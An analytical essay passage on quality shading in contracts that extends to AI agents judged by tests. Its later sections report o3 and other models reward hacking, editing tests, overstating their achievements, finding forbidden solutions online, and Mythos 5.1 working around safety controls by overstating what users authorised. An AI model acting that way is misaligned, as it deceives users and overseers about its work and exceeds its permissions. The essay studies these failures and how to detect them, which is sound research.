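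Sellers protected themselves by raising their bids. With half of the price withheld, a bid of 60 guaranteed a seller at least 30 points, enough to cover the cost of low quality. With 75 percent withheld, the same protection required a bid of 120, but the highest bid allowed was 80. Many sellers in the 75 percent group gradually stopped bidding, and by the end about half of that group's auctions received no bids. Nearly all of the remaining sellers delivered high quality. When lost deals are included, the 75 percent group did not produce significantly more total value than the 50 percent group.

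Real buyers also keep money they should release. Walker and colleagues cite a 2017 consultation for the British government that found late payment and non-payment of retainage were common, especially for smaller firms lower in the subcontracting chain. In California, a school district held on to more than half a million dollars owed to the contractor FTR, which won the dispute in 2015 after many years. The buyer may have a genuine complaint, and outsiders often can't tell whether it does. Walker and colleagues suggest that a protected scheme hold the money so that the buyer can't keep it unfairly.

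The experiment is most relevant to work whose quality the buyer can judge but could not prove in court. It provides little evidence about hidden defects, because every buyer learned the quality before deciding how much to pay. The amounts withheld were also far larger than typical retainage. On the $6,000 garden wall, retainage of 5 percent would be $300. A mason who saves $400 on cement could lose the full $300 and still come out $100 ahead, and the homeowner will probably release the money anyway because the wall looks fine.

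### Letting the buyer refuse the lowest bid

When the lowest bid must win, competition can push the price so low that good work loses money. Sellers paid in full in advance received an average of 35 points, but high quality cost 40. A buyer who can choose a higher bid might accept 60 and hope the seller spends 40 on high quality, which would leave each with a profit of 20.

Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Fugger, Katok and Wambach (2019) that gave buyers this choice. The buyers knew nothing about the sellers' past conduct, and each pair dealt only once. Prices and quality both rose substantially. Fugger and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes, since a seller who receives a generous price may be unwilling to leave the buyer with a loss.

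Buyers who can see how sellers behaved before don't have to rely on goodwill. In an experiment by Brosig-Koch and Heinrich (2014), quality and buyers' profits were both significantly higher when buyers could use that information to choose among bids than when the lowest bid won automatically.

Many public buyers can't choose this freely, because officials may use that freedom to favor their friends. It may also make it easier for bidders to collude. A narrower power, such as checking whether a very low bid is realistic, carries less of this risk. Decarolis found that such checks prevented worse performance in Italy but gave up part of the saving.

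### Reputation and repeat business

The hope of repeat work discourages skimping only if the customer is likely to discover it before offering the next job. Suppose the mason can save $400 by skimping, and the homeowner will give him another job worth $1,000 in profit unless she finds out. Honest work earns him more if the chance that she finds out in time is above 40 percent. For skimped mortar that lasts five winters before failing, that chance is close to zero. Acea's audits made repeat business a much stronger incentive by revealing faults while the contractor still hoped for more work.

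Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, collected data on 230 projects by 125 Indian software firms. They found that both the original contract terms and the renegotiated outcome varied with firm characteristics that probably reflect reputation. This suggests that clients treat well-known suppliers differently, but the evidence concerns contract terms, not software quality.

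A new firm may have to lose money at first to earn its reputation. Olken points out in *Firms/Contracts Lecture 1* that contracts should therefore change as a relationship develops. Reputation may also protect established firms from newcomers who would do equally good work, a cost to buyers that measures of defects will not capture.

Gopal and Koka studied flexibility between the Bangalore software vendor and its clients. The vendor's business managers rated how far the two sides had been willing to depart from the contract on payment, warranties, installation and testing, disputes, and project management. Flexibility was greater when the client had bought from the vendor before, and when the requirements were unstable.

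More flexible projects had higher quality ratings only under time-and-materials contracts, and were more profitable for the vendor only under fixed-price contracts. Gopal and Koka's explanation is that flexibility helps whichever side bears more of the risk. Under a fixed price, for example, a client might relax a requirement that would have caused the vendor a loss.

They also suggest that fixed-price clients are flexible because a vendor under less financial pressure is less likely to skimp. Their results give this little support, since the extra flexibility was not associated with better software. The same managers rated both flexibility and quality, so someone who remembered a project fondly might have scored both highly. That could explain the link between flexibility and quality under time-and-materials contracts, though the same bias would probably have produced a link under fixed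 prices too.

Gopal and Koka found that repeat business was itself associated with higher quality and lower vendor profit, after allowing for other differences between projects. The vendor may have put more into projects for clients it wanted to keep, or clients may have returned because they had been getting good software at a good price.

### Strict clauses and flexible ones

Buyers often respond to bad work by writing stricter contracts. *The Impact of Contract Functions on Contractors' Performance Behaviors* (2025) examined how stricter contracts relate to contractors' conduct, using a survey of 345 people who managed projects for Chinese contractors and interviews with nine experts. It applies Hart and Moore's distinction between the letter and the spirit of a contract.

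The survey asked about three kinds of clause. Control clauses set out requirements, monitoring and penalties. Coordination clauses cover how the two sides communicate and make decisions, and adaptation clauses cover how they handle changes. Each figure in the table is the difference in behaviour, in standard deviations, associated with one standard deviation more of the corresponding kind of clause.

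| Type of clause | Doing the minimum | Doing more than the contract requires |
|---|---|---|
| Control | +0.26 | −0.25 |
| Coordination | +0.19 | +0.25 |
| Adaptation | −0.20 | +0.29 |

Strict control clauses were associated with more minimal compliance. The experts said that contractors see heavy monitoring and penalties as signs of distrust and then focus on avoiding blame. Contractors were less likely to do only the minimum when the contract had clear rules for changes, perhaps because they could expect to be paid for fixing unexpected problems. Coordination clauses were associated with more of both minimal compliance and cooperation. Some contractors apparently used joint decision-making to solve problems, while others used it to delay decisions or shift responsibility.

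These links are modest, and the clauses and other factors in the model explained only 10 to 14 percent of the variation in behaviour. It is also unclear whether the clauses cause the behaviour, because a buyer who expects trouble from a contractor will probably write a stricter contract. Even minimal compliance would be a large improvement for a buyer whose contractors pass a quarter of the required items, as Acea's did.

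Acea's contractors could win more work by scoring well, whereas control clauses mostly threaten penalties. This difference may explain why Acea got better results with a great deal of control, which seems to contradict the survey. In the survey, contractors who expected future business from the client behaved differently from those who did not, which fits this explanation. Past cooperation made no significant difference.

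Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Contractual Flexibility Always Good for Relationship Quality among the Parties*, surveyed 312 parties to construction projects and separated flexibility written into the contract from flexibility the parties show while carrying it out. Both were associated with better relationships. Flexibility in carrying out the contract usually mattered more, but written flexibility mattered more where one side could not easily observe what the other was doing. They measured trust and satisfaction, not the quality of the buildings, and clients may be satisfied because they haven't noticed a contractor's shortcuts.

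### What each remedy needs

No single remedy suits every buyer, because each one depends on something that a particular buyer may lack.

| Remedy | What the buyer must be able to see | What else it needs | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits that count toward future awards | Quality during the work or soon after | More contracts to award, and legal permission | Contractors may neglect whatever the audits leave out |
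| Retainage | Quality before she releases the money | A buyer whom suppliers trust, or somebody neutral to hold the money | Higher bids and fewer bidders |
| Freedom to refuse the lowest bid | Preferably the bidders' past work | Suppliers who return a favour, or who care about their record | Higher prices, favouritism and collusion |
| Repeat business | Quality before the next contract | A supplier who values that contract | Less room for new suppliers |
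| Clear rules for changes | What has changed and what it costs | A buyer who applies the rules fairly | More work and negotiation when plans change |
| Penalties | Evidence that would convince a judge | A court that decides within a useful time | Legal fees and delay |

Acea's contracts had always included penalties, but it never enforced them because the Italian courts were too slow. The audits worked without the courts because Acea could use its own records to award the next contract. A private company in a country with fast courts might benefit more from penalties, but only for faults it can prove.

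Large buyers have a clear advantage. Acea awarded about 43 of these contracts a year, so a contractor who lost Acea's good opinion stood to lose a lot of work. A company that commissions a new payroll system once in 15 years can't make that threat, but it can ask the vendor's earlier clients how their systems turned out. It can also split the work into stages and tell the vendor that getting the next stage depends on how well it does the current one.

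The homeowner has even less to bargain with. She will probably never buy another wall, and any retainage she could reasonably demand is smaller than what the mason can save by skimping. But she can ask to see the trench before he pours the concrete, or pay a surveyor to look at it. She could then catch a shallow footing while it is still cheap to fix, though she couldn't check the mortar this way.

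## Do AI agents cut corners when they are judged by acceptance tests?

AI agents often produce work that passes its tests but that an expert would reject, and some models have cheated on tests after researchers told them not to. Few studies check whether the agent could have done better, so it is much less clear how much of this is quality shading. The most detailed experiments use models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models do far more work to a professional standard, but the best of them still fails on more than half of the freelance jobs in one large test.

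### Telling shading from inability

A mason who never learned to mix mortar builds the same weak wall as one who is saving cement. If the homeowner said she would have the mortar tested, only the second mason's work would improve. Researchers can similarly check whether an AI agent is cutting corners or lacks skill by repeating a task with a change that gives the agent no new skill.

| Change to the task | What it suggests if the work improves |
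|---|---|
| Tell the agent that criteria it can't see will count | It could have done better the first time |
| Give it an honest way to stop and report a problem | It had cheated although it could recognise the problem |
| Give it more time or money | It ran short, if it had used up its first budget |
| Have a critic point out the faults | It can repair faults that it doesn't find by itself |

If the work doesn't improve, inability is the more likely explanation, though the agent may just have ignored the new instruction. The announcement about unseen criteria also has to be general, because if the researcher lists the missing items, the agent may do better only because it has a fuller description of the job.

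Shading is deliberate by definition, and better work on a second attempt does not prove that the first was deliberately worse. Asking the model whether its plan is what the user intended helps, because if it correctly answers no, misunderstanding is a poor explanation for what it did.

A model could also do badly on purpose for reasons unrelated to saving effort. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, judged in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. It also found many cases of the model cheating, so a model that isn't underperforming strategically may still cheat.

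### A patch that passed 26 tests

Code that works today but is hard to maintain is the closest software equivalent of cheap mortar. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. People had already done these tasks, in 1.3 hours on average, and had written tests for them, which the agent did not see.

One task asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. Computers store some emoji as several characters in a row. A family emoji, for example, can be a man, a woman, a girl and a boy joined by invisible characters, and an ordinary cutting function may cut between them.

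The human developer had written 26 tests covering ten kinds of input. One took the first three letters of "hello" and expected "hel". Another took the second character from a row of three emoji (a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand) and expected the pizza. Others used Hindi and Chinese text, counted positions from the end, or tried to take more text than there was. The agent's patch (its proposed change to the program) passed all 26 tests, and METR considered the function correct.

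METR's reviewer still found four kinds of fault in the patch. The agent had not written adequate tests of its own, the documentation was missing or below the project's standard, there were formatting problems, and the code was longer than necessary. The extra code included redundant checks on the type of input and a new way of counting emoji, although the library already had a function for that. If the library's developers changed how they count emoji, they would have to find and change the agent's version too. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix everything.

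Only part of this looks like saving effort. The agent left out tests and documentation, but it wrote more code than the human did and added unnecessary error checks. This differs from a contractor skimping on materials, who would not usually supply extra.

Across all the tasks, the agent passed the tests in 38 percent of its runs. METR reviewed 15 patches by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use.

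| Fault | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Inadequate tests | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor code | 50% | 64% |

The passing patches needed an estimated 26 minutes of repairs on average. There were only four, so each accounts for 25 percentage points in the table. METR's own staff reviewed the patches, and the two projects have unusually high standards.

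Because the agent never saw the tests, it could not have limited its work to what they checked. The result shows that the tests missed a lot, not that the agent exploited them. METR had told the agent to test its solution and run the project's formatting checks, so a lack of instructions does not fully explain those faults. But METR didn't repeat the tasks with a warning that documentation and code quality would count. It thinks instructions written for each project, with good examples, might close some of the gap.

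METR had explicitly forbidden the agent to look at later versions of the code, but in several runs the agent found the human developer's finished patch online. METR excluded those runs from the results.

### What maintainers would accept

Maintainers of open-source projects decide which patches to accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real open-source software problems with tests for each solution. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

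METR also showed the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68 percent. To account for this strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68 percent, so an approval rate of 34 percent would become a score of 50. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests were not good enough for the maintainers. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

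Some rejected patches had only stylistic faults, but others broke unrelated code or did not solve the original problem. Maintainers accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Opus 4's failures were more often limited to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially worse than the Anthropic models.

The gap between test results and maintainers' judgement matters for anyone using test scores to decide how large a job to give an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when tests judged the work, but that time fell to about eight minutes when maintainers judged it. METR considers the exact times unreliable but is confident that the difference is large.

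METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the agents look better. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and expects that better instructions would resolve many of the problems. Because the agents had no second attempt, the study can't show whether the problems came from carelessness or inability.

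Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests may reject a different solution that is just as good. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed some patches that had failed the tests for 27 tasks and found valid patches for only one task.

### Answers that satisfy only the scoring program

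Agents can also pass a test by producing the expected answer without doing the work, which is called specification gaming or reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 doing this on tests of programming and AI research. In one case, o3 was asked to write a fast program and submitted code that looked up the answer the scoring program had already computed.

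METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high, or about 30 percent, on a set of AI research tasks, including one task where o3 reward hacked in every run. METR suggests that o3 did this more often on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring program, or because those tasks were harder. The true rates may be higher, since each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

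Misunderstanding the user's intention does not explain all of this cheating. METR showed o3 one of its own cheating plans and asked ten times whether it followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered yes.

o3 may have cheated partly because it could not reach such high scores honestly, but it could have submitted a slower program that worked. METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knows of only one who cheated in this way. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

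Instructions did little to stop o3 from cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that o3 cheated on one task in 80 percent of runs with the original instructions and in 95 percent when the instructions asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. METR ran each version 20 times, so the rates represent 16 and 19 runs, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time if the change in instructions had no effect. In another version, o3 was told that it was helping scientists with research that had real consequences, and it still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

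o3 usually described its method openly in the code or its other output, whereas a shading contractor hides what he has done. METR also notes that the resulting programs tended to fail in obvious ways. A buyer would probably have noticed the shortcut by reading the code or trying the program, but not by looking only at the score.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* from short programming problems and repairs to large software projects, altering the tests to contradict the instructions so that no agent could pass honestly. For example, an agent might be told to write a function that recognises prime numbers, when one of the tests passes only if the function classes 7 as not prime. The agent can pass only by changing the test, making an exception for 7, or using some other trick.

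The researchers told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Agents could submit up to ten times and learned which tests they had failed. When a single test had the wrong answer, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks on the large projects but only 2.9 percent on the short problems.

Zhong and colleagues also made a version that kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it. They used this version to find out what would reduce the cheating.

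| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions, large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, large projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag the problem and quit, large projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
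| Option to flag the problem and quit, large projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

This is the best evidence that agents cheat even when they could act honestly. They only had to stop and explain the contradiction, which takes much less skill than solving the original problem. GPT-5 could evidently recognise most of the contradictions, because it stopped cheating on nearly all the short problems once the instructions were strict enough. The large projects might have been harder only because their contradictions were harder to spot, but the option to quit helped GPT-5 there too.

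The option to quit reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1 than in the OpenAI models. Its effect on the OpenAI models suggests that the original setup encouraged cheating. In that setup, an agent had to continue for a fixed number of turns, even after saying that the task was impossible, and it received a new failure report each time.

The strict instructions may have worked better than METR's warnings because they gave the agents an alternative to cheating. Zhong and colleagues told the agents that they could stop, and that a correct program mattered more than passing the tests. METR asked o3 not to cheat, but a good score was still the goal. The tasks were also very different, so this explanation is only a guess.

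Some of what counted as cheating may have been well meant. Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated on the large projects by changing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. A programmer who found a test that called 7 a composite number might correct it and say so, and many employers would be pleased. The agents had been explicitly told not to change the tests, but doing so is a milder fault than rigging a program to give a wrong answer.

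The cheating rates come from tasks that have no honest solution, so they also don't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary work, where one exists. The agents in these tests are closer to a builder whose drawings can't be built and whose inspector won't listen to objections.

Buyers can limit this cheating without relying on the agent's honesty. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved more of their performance on those tasks and stopped the crudest method of cheating, which was editing the tests. Other AI models that reviewed the agents' work caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on short problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on the large projects.

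### Missing tests and unsupported claims

Agents also tend to leave too few tests for the next programmer. In METR's 2025 study, every patch that passed the human tests had inadequate tests of its own, although METR had asked the agent to test its work and include any scripts it used. The agent may have checked the code properly without turning those checks into permanent tests. The buyer is still worse off, because a later change could break the function without anyone noticing.

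There is less evidence from everyday use. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers pull requests (patches submitted for approval) in established GitHub projects. Of 230 pull requests by AI agents that projects accepted between May 7 and June 5, 2026, 44.3 percent had no human reviewer on GitHub. The share that added or changed tests was 17.5 percent for Google's Jules, 19.2 percent for Devin, 28.3 percent for GitHub Copilot, 35.8 percent for Cursor and 40.8 percent for OpenAI's Codex.

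Those shares are only a rough guide. A corrected spelling mistake needs no new test, and an agent that deleted an inconvenient test would count as having changed one. Without figures for similar human patches, we cannot tell whether the agents tested less than people do. The lack of review is more worrying, because the faults METR found were ones that only a reader would catch. Codex's pull requests typically went from submission to acceptance in 11 minutes. A developer may have read the code before submitting it, but that leaves little time for anyone else to study it.

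An agent that reports work it has not done is a worse problem for the buyer. A contractor who reports a test he never ran has committed fraud, but an AI agent may be repeating the kind of sentence that usually ends such a report. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it had completed a task or to ignore explicit constraints. This suggests progress, but a comparison with earlier models doesn't show how often the model still does these things.

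METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) also found that agents overstated their achievements on tasks where they could not easily improve by trial and error against a score. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the research covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the problem was not limited to cheap or outdated models. Neither finding distinguishes false claims to have run a particular test from other exaggerations.

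### Work that meets the wording of a brief

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures how well agents do jobs that clients have paid freelancers for, including architecture, video, design and data analysis. Its 240 projects had a median price of $200 and took professionals an average of 28.9 hours. Reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it, a standard closer to the intent of a contract than to its exact wording.

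The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives an example of work that looks right but misses the purpose. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator when it should have based it on the 3D model, which was crude and misshapen.

Anyone who checked only for a realistic picture of a bathroom would have accepted the job. But a client orders such a picture to see how her own bathroom will look, and this one didn't show that. The 3D model may have been poor because GPT-5.5 was unable to build a better one. Substituting a different picture is harder to excuse, because GPT-5.5 could have delivered a picture of the model it had made.

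The newest scores suggest that many of the earlier failures on these jobs occurred because the models lacked the ability to do them. The figures for the last three models in the table come from *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), which takes them from Anthropic's published comparisons.

| Model | Share of jobs a client would accept |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch in 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
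| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

Scores rose steadily with each more capable model, which suggests that the early agents were unable to do these jobs rather than skimping on them. But training may also have made the newer models more thorough, and they had better tools and larger budgets. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each job. By the time of Fable 5, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which is not far below what the typical client paid a person.

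Part of the improvement came from adding a critic, a second agent that opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work and seldom examined it critically. With the critic, larger budgets led to better results, though the Center gives no figure for the gain. The agents could therefore fix some of the faults, but the experiment doesn't show whether they had lacked the judgement to find them or a reason to look.

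An automatic acceptance test would have missed many of the remaining faults. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until it accepted earlier models' jobs about as often as human reviewers did. It then accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 jobs (17.9 percent), while human reviewers accepted 15 (6.25 percent). The judge could not use professional software well enough to open and inspect a 3D project, so it was poorly equipped to catch faults like the bathroom picture.

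METR's report on early 2026 gives more direct evidence that agents read tasks narrowly. When tasks had no easy score to improve, agents made serious errors and came up with reasons for doing an easier version. An agent that argues for the easier version has at least recognized that a harder one exists, though it may also be unable to do it.

Good tests sometimes catch an agent reading a request too narrowly. One task in METR's 2025 study was to make a testing tool accept a new way of naming data types. The agent did what the title of the request asked, but its code ignored any special settings that a user had registered for a named type. A comment under the request had suggested treating these names much like an existing feature. The patch failed because two of the human developer's tests covered the special settings.

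In another task, the agent wrote a function that skipped gaps in a list, while the human's function did not. The request did not mention gaps, no test covered them, and METR's reviewer thought either choice was reasonable. An evaluator who counted every departure from the human version as a narrow reading would blame the agent for a vague request.

Agents at the end of 2026 still fall short of what employers expect. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) then tested two newer models and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard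 Epoch sets for employees. These scores don't show why the models fell short.

### Stopping early and asking for more

Very little is known about whether agents do anything like what contractors do when they recover money through change orders. An agent in these experiments has no price to renegotiate. The closest equivalents would be stopping early, postponing work, or declaring it out of scope, so that the user has to pay for another run.

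AI agents often left work unfinished in 2025. In Scale Labs' analysis of failed freelance jobs, 35.7 percent were incomplete, with videos cut short or files missing. Poor quality affected 45.6 percent, and a job could have both faults. The agents could spend up to $30 per job, and the analysis does not separate those that ran out of money from those that stopped with money left. An agent would resemble a contractor who withholds work to get more money only if it was able to do the work and stopped with money left.

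Agents also sometimes do more than their user has allowed. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety controls or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This differs from reading the job too narrowly, and rules against one problem may encourage the other, because an agent strictly ordered to do nothing without permission can justify stopping to ask instead of finishing the work.

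Stopping is often the right thing to do, so a count of unfinished jobs would be misleading. When GPT-5 quit the impossible tasks instead of cheating, it did what the researchers wanted. To detect when an agent stops on jobs it could finish, researchers could use jobs that the same agent has already finished within a known budget, and vary whether it may ask for a second paid run. Suppose an agent finishes 90 of 100 such jobs when it has only one run, but finishes 60 and asks for more money on the other 40 when a second run is available. It would then be stopping early on at least 30 jobs that it could have finished in one run, and the user would pay twice for them.

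## How far do a contractor's incentives apply to an AI agent?

Developers often train AI agents by rewarding them only for passing tests, which encourages shortcuts much as a fixed price does for contractors. Agents have a weaker incentive than contractors to save effort, because only some training penalises working longer. A company that sells an agent's work at a set price per job is the closest match to a fixed-price contractor, since it keeps whatever it saves on computing.

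### What it takes for shading to pay

The mason gains by skimping on mortar when three conditions hold. The homeowner pays the same for any wall that passes her inspection, the mason keeps what he saves on mortar, and the homeowner cares about something that she doesn't check. If any of these conditions is missing, he has no reason to skimp.

Coding agents often meet the first condition. Many learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), a patch scored 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The tests checked that the patch fixed the reported problem and didn't break anything else. Clear code and good documentation didn't raise the score. The third condition is then hard to avoid because, as METR found, maintainers want many things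 that tests don't cover.

A reward for passing doesn't supply the second condition by itself. An agent that checks its work thoroughly and one that barely checks it both score 1. But developers pay for computing, so some of them penalise length. *FrogNano* (2026) trained a small coding agent with this reward for a successful attempt:

R = 1 if n ≤ N,

R = 1 − α ln(n/N) if n > N.

Here n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the agent writes, N is the number it can write without penalty, and α sets the strength of the penalty. An agent that solves the task but hits a limit on tokens, turns or time gets only 0.5.

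| | Fixed-price contractor | Agent under *FrogNano*'s reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted work | Earns the price minus his costs | Earns 1, less a penalty for tokens above the allowance |
| Cheap work made even cheaper | Keeps the extra saving | Gains nothing once it is within the allowance |
| Rejected work | Still bears his costs | Earns 0, however long it tried |

Suppose the allowance is 20,000 tokens and α is 0.1. An agent has used its allowance to write a patch with an 80 percent chance of passing. Another 20,000 tokens of checking would reduce the reward for a pass from 1 to 0.93, so the checks increase the agent's expected reward only if they raise the chance of passing above 86 percent. Checks that find only faults the scoring tests miss can't raise that chance, so training will discourage them.

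Other penalties put less pressure on checking. The penalty in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* applies to individual responses of more than 2,048 tokens, so an agent can still do a lot of checking in short steps.

### Shortcuts that agents learn

There is good evidence that rewarding passed tests can teach agents to cheat. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports how often agents took shortcuts before defences were added. Agents read the project's version history, which can contain the solution, at rates of 4.6 to 20.5 percent. They edited test files at rates of 2.4 to 19.4 percent and downloaded the reference solution 1.9 percent of the time.

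The rate can go much higher. In *hacktrace* (2026), 95.9 percent of one model's passing attempts were cheats after ordinary training on passed tests. The researchers deliberately chose a setup in which the model would learn to cheat, so the figure shows how much cheating such training can produce rather than how much coding agents usually do.

These shortcuts would benefit an agent even without a penalty on length, because they make a pass more likely. A mason who skimps on a wall could have built it properly, whereas an agent may cheat because it has little chance of passing honestly. Cheating sometimes takes the agent more work than an honest attempt would have.

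There is much less evidence that length penalties reduce checking. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a model to judge computer code and measured "hack success", apparently how often the model found an input that broke a faulty program. In a run with the penalty always on, the median number of turns fell by 30 percent, from 10 to 7, while hack success fell by only about 5 percent, from 62.3 to 59.1 percent. Much of the work the model dropped was therefore probably unnecessary. But the researchers were measuring hack success, and checks that nobody measures could fall much further.

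Another, gentler penalty applied only to long attempts that had already scored well, on problems where at least a quarter of the attempts tied for the best score. Without any penalty, average reward fell late in the run, but with this one it did not, so keeping work short doesn't have to make it worse.

A token budget that a user sets for a single job is more like a deadline than a fixed price. The agent earns nothing by finishing under it, but may run out of tokens before it has checked its work. Researchers could measure the effect on checking by giving an agent the same jobs with small and large budgets and counting the tests it runs. There seems to be little published evidence of this kind.

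### Can an agent shade without wanting money?

Economic models of contracts assume that each side wants something for itself, as the mason wants the $400. An AI model has no bank account, so the theory may seem not to apply to it.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) raises an objection to its own comparison between contractors and AI agents. The designer sets an AI agent's goal, so in principle the two share that goal and the agent needs no incentive to behave well. The paper replies that the agent acts on the reward its designer wrote down, which may differ from what the designer wanted. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to go in circles hitting the targets that gave points, and never finished the race.

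"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" calls an agent "weakly strategic" if it earns a high reward even when that leaves people worse off, which doesn't require it to plot against anyone. The paper uses "strongly strategic" for possible future systems that would resist shutdown or manipulate people to protect their rewards.

Training can make an agent act like a contractor even if the agent has no desire to save anything. Suppose an agent attempts one task four times and is scored with the formula from *FrogNano*, using the same allowance and penalty as before. In two attempts, the agent stops as soon as the code seems to work, and passes after 20,000 tokens. In the third, it passes after 60,000 tokens because it also tests unusual inputs. The fourth attempt fails. A common training method compares each attempt's score with the group's average, which is 0.72 here.

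| Attempt | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Quick pass (two attempts) | 1.00 | +0.28 |
| Thorough pass | 0.89 | +0.17 |
| Failure | 0 | −0.72 |

Training reinforces all three passes, but the quick ones about two-thirds more strongly. Over thousands of tasks, quick passes will tend to replace thorough ones unless the extra testing prevents enough failures. *FrogNano* leaves out groups in which every attempt had the same result, so its penalty has no effect on tasks the agent always solves.

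This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but an agent trained this way still differs from a contractor. The mason can work out how much money he would keep by skimping on each job. An agent carries habits from training into jobs where it gains nothing by being quick, so it might skimp even for a user who would gladly pay for more tokens. A cost-plus contract removes the mason's reason to skimp, but a generous budget may not change the agent's habits unless the user also asks for more checking.

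A habit like this also may not count as quality shading, which is deliberate by definition, although the buyer gets the same weak code either way. This account of training has no equivalent of the resentment that leads suppliers to shade in Hart and Moore's model.

### How law and custom fill the gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper is mainly about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people they affect really want. They compare the reward that guides an agent to an incomplete contract, which does not specify what should happen in every situation.

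Contracts and rewards are incomplete for similar reasons. Nobody can think of every situation in advance, and writing more terms takes time and money. Some terms can't be enforced in court because nobody can verify them, and some behavior can't be rewarded because no known method can teach it. Contract writers and reward designers may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that badly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

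"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" illustrates the difference between people and machines with a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. After training, somebody puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't take vases into account. A person with an equally brief contract would walk around the vase, because law and custom have in effect added a term to her contract. She knows that she might have to pay for the vase, lose the job or damage her reputation, and she would probably feel guilty too.

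A rule against breaking things would not solve the robot's problem. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people need urgently, and then hardly anyone would care about a broken vase. But if the vase were sacred to those same people, they might care a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want an agent to predict which actions the people around it would condemn, and to count that condemnation against those actions, rather than rely on a fixed list of values built in by its designers.

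An agent could understand an unwritten term without giving it enough weight. This seems to have happened with OpenAI's o3, which could tell that one of its cheating plans went against the user's intention but had cheated anyway.

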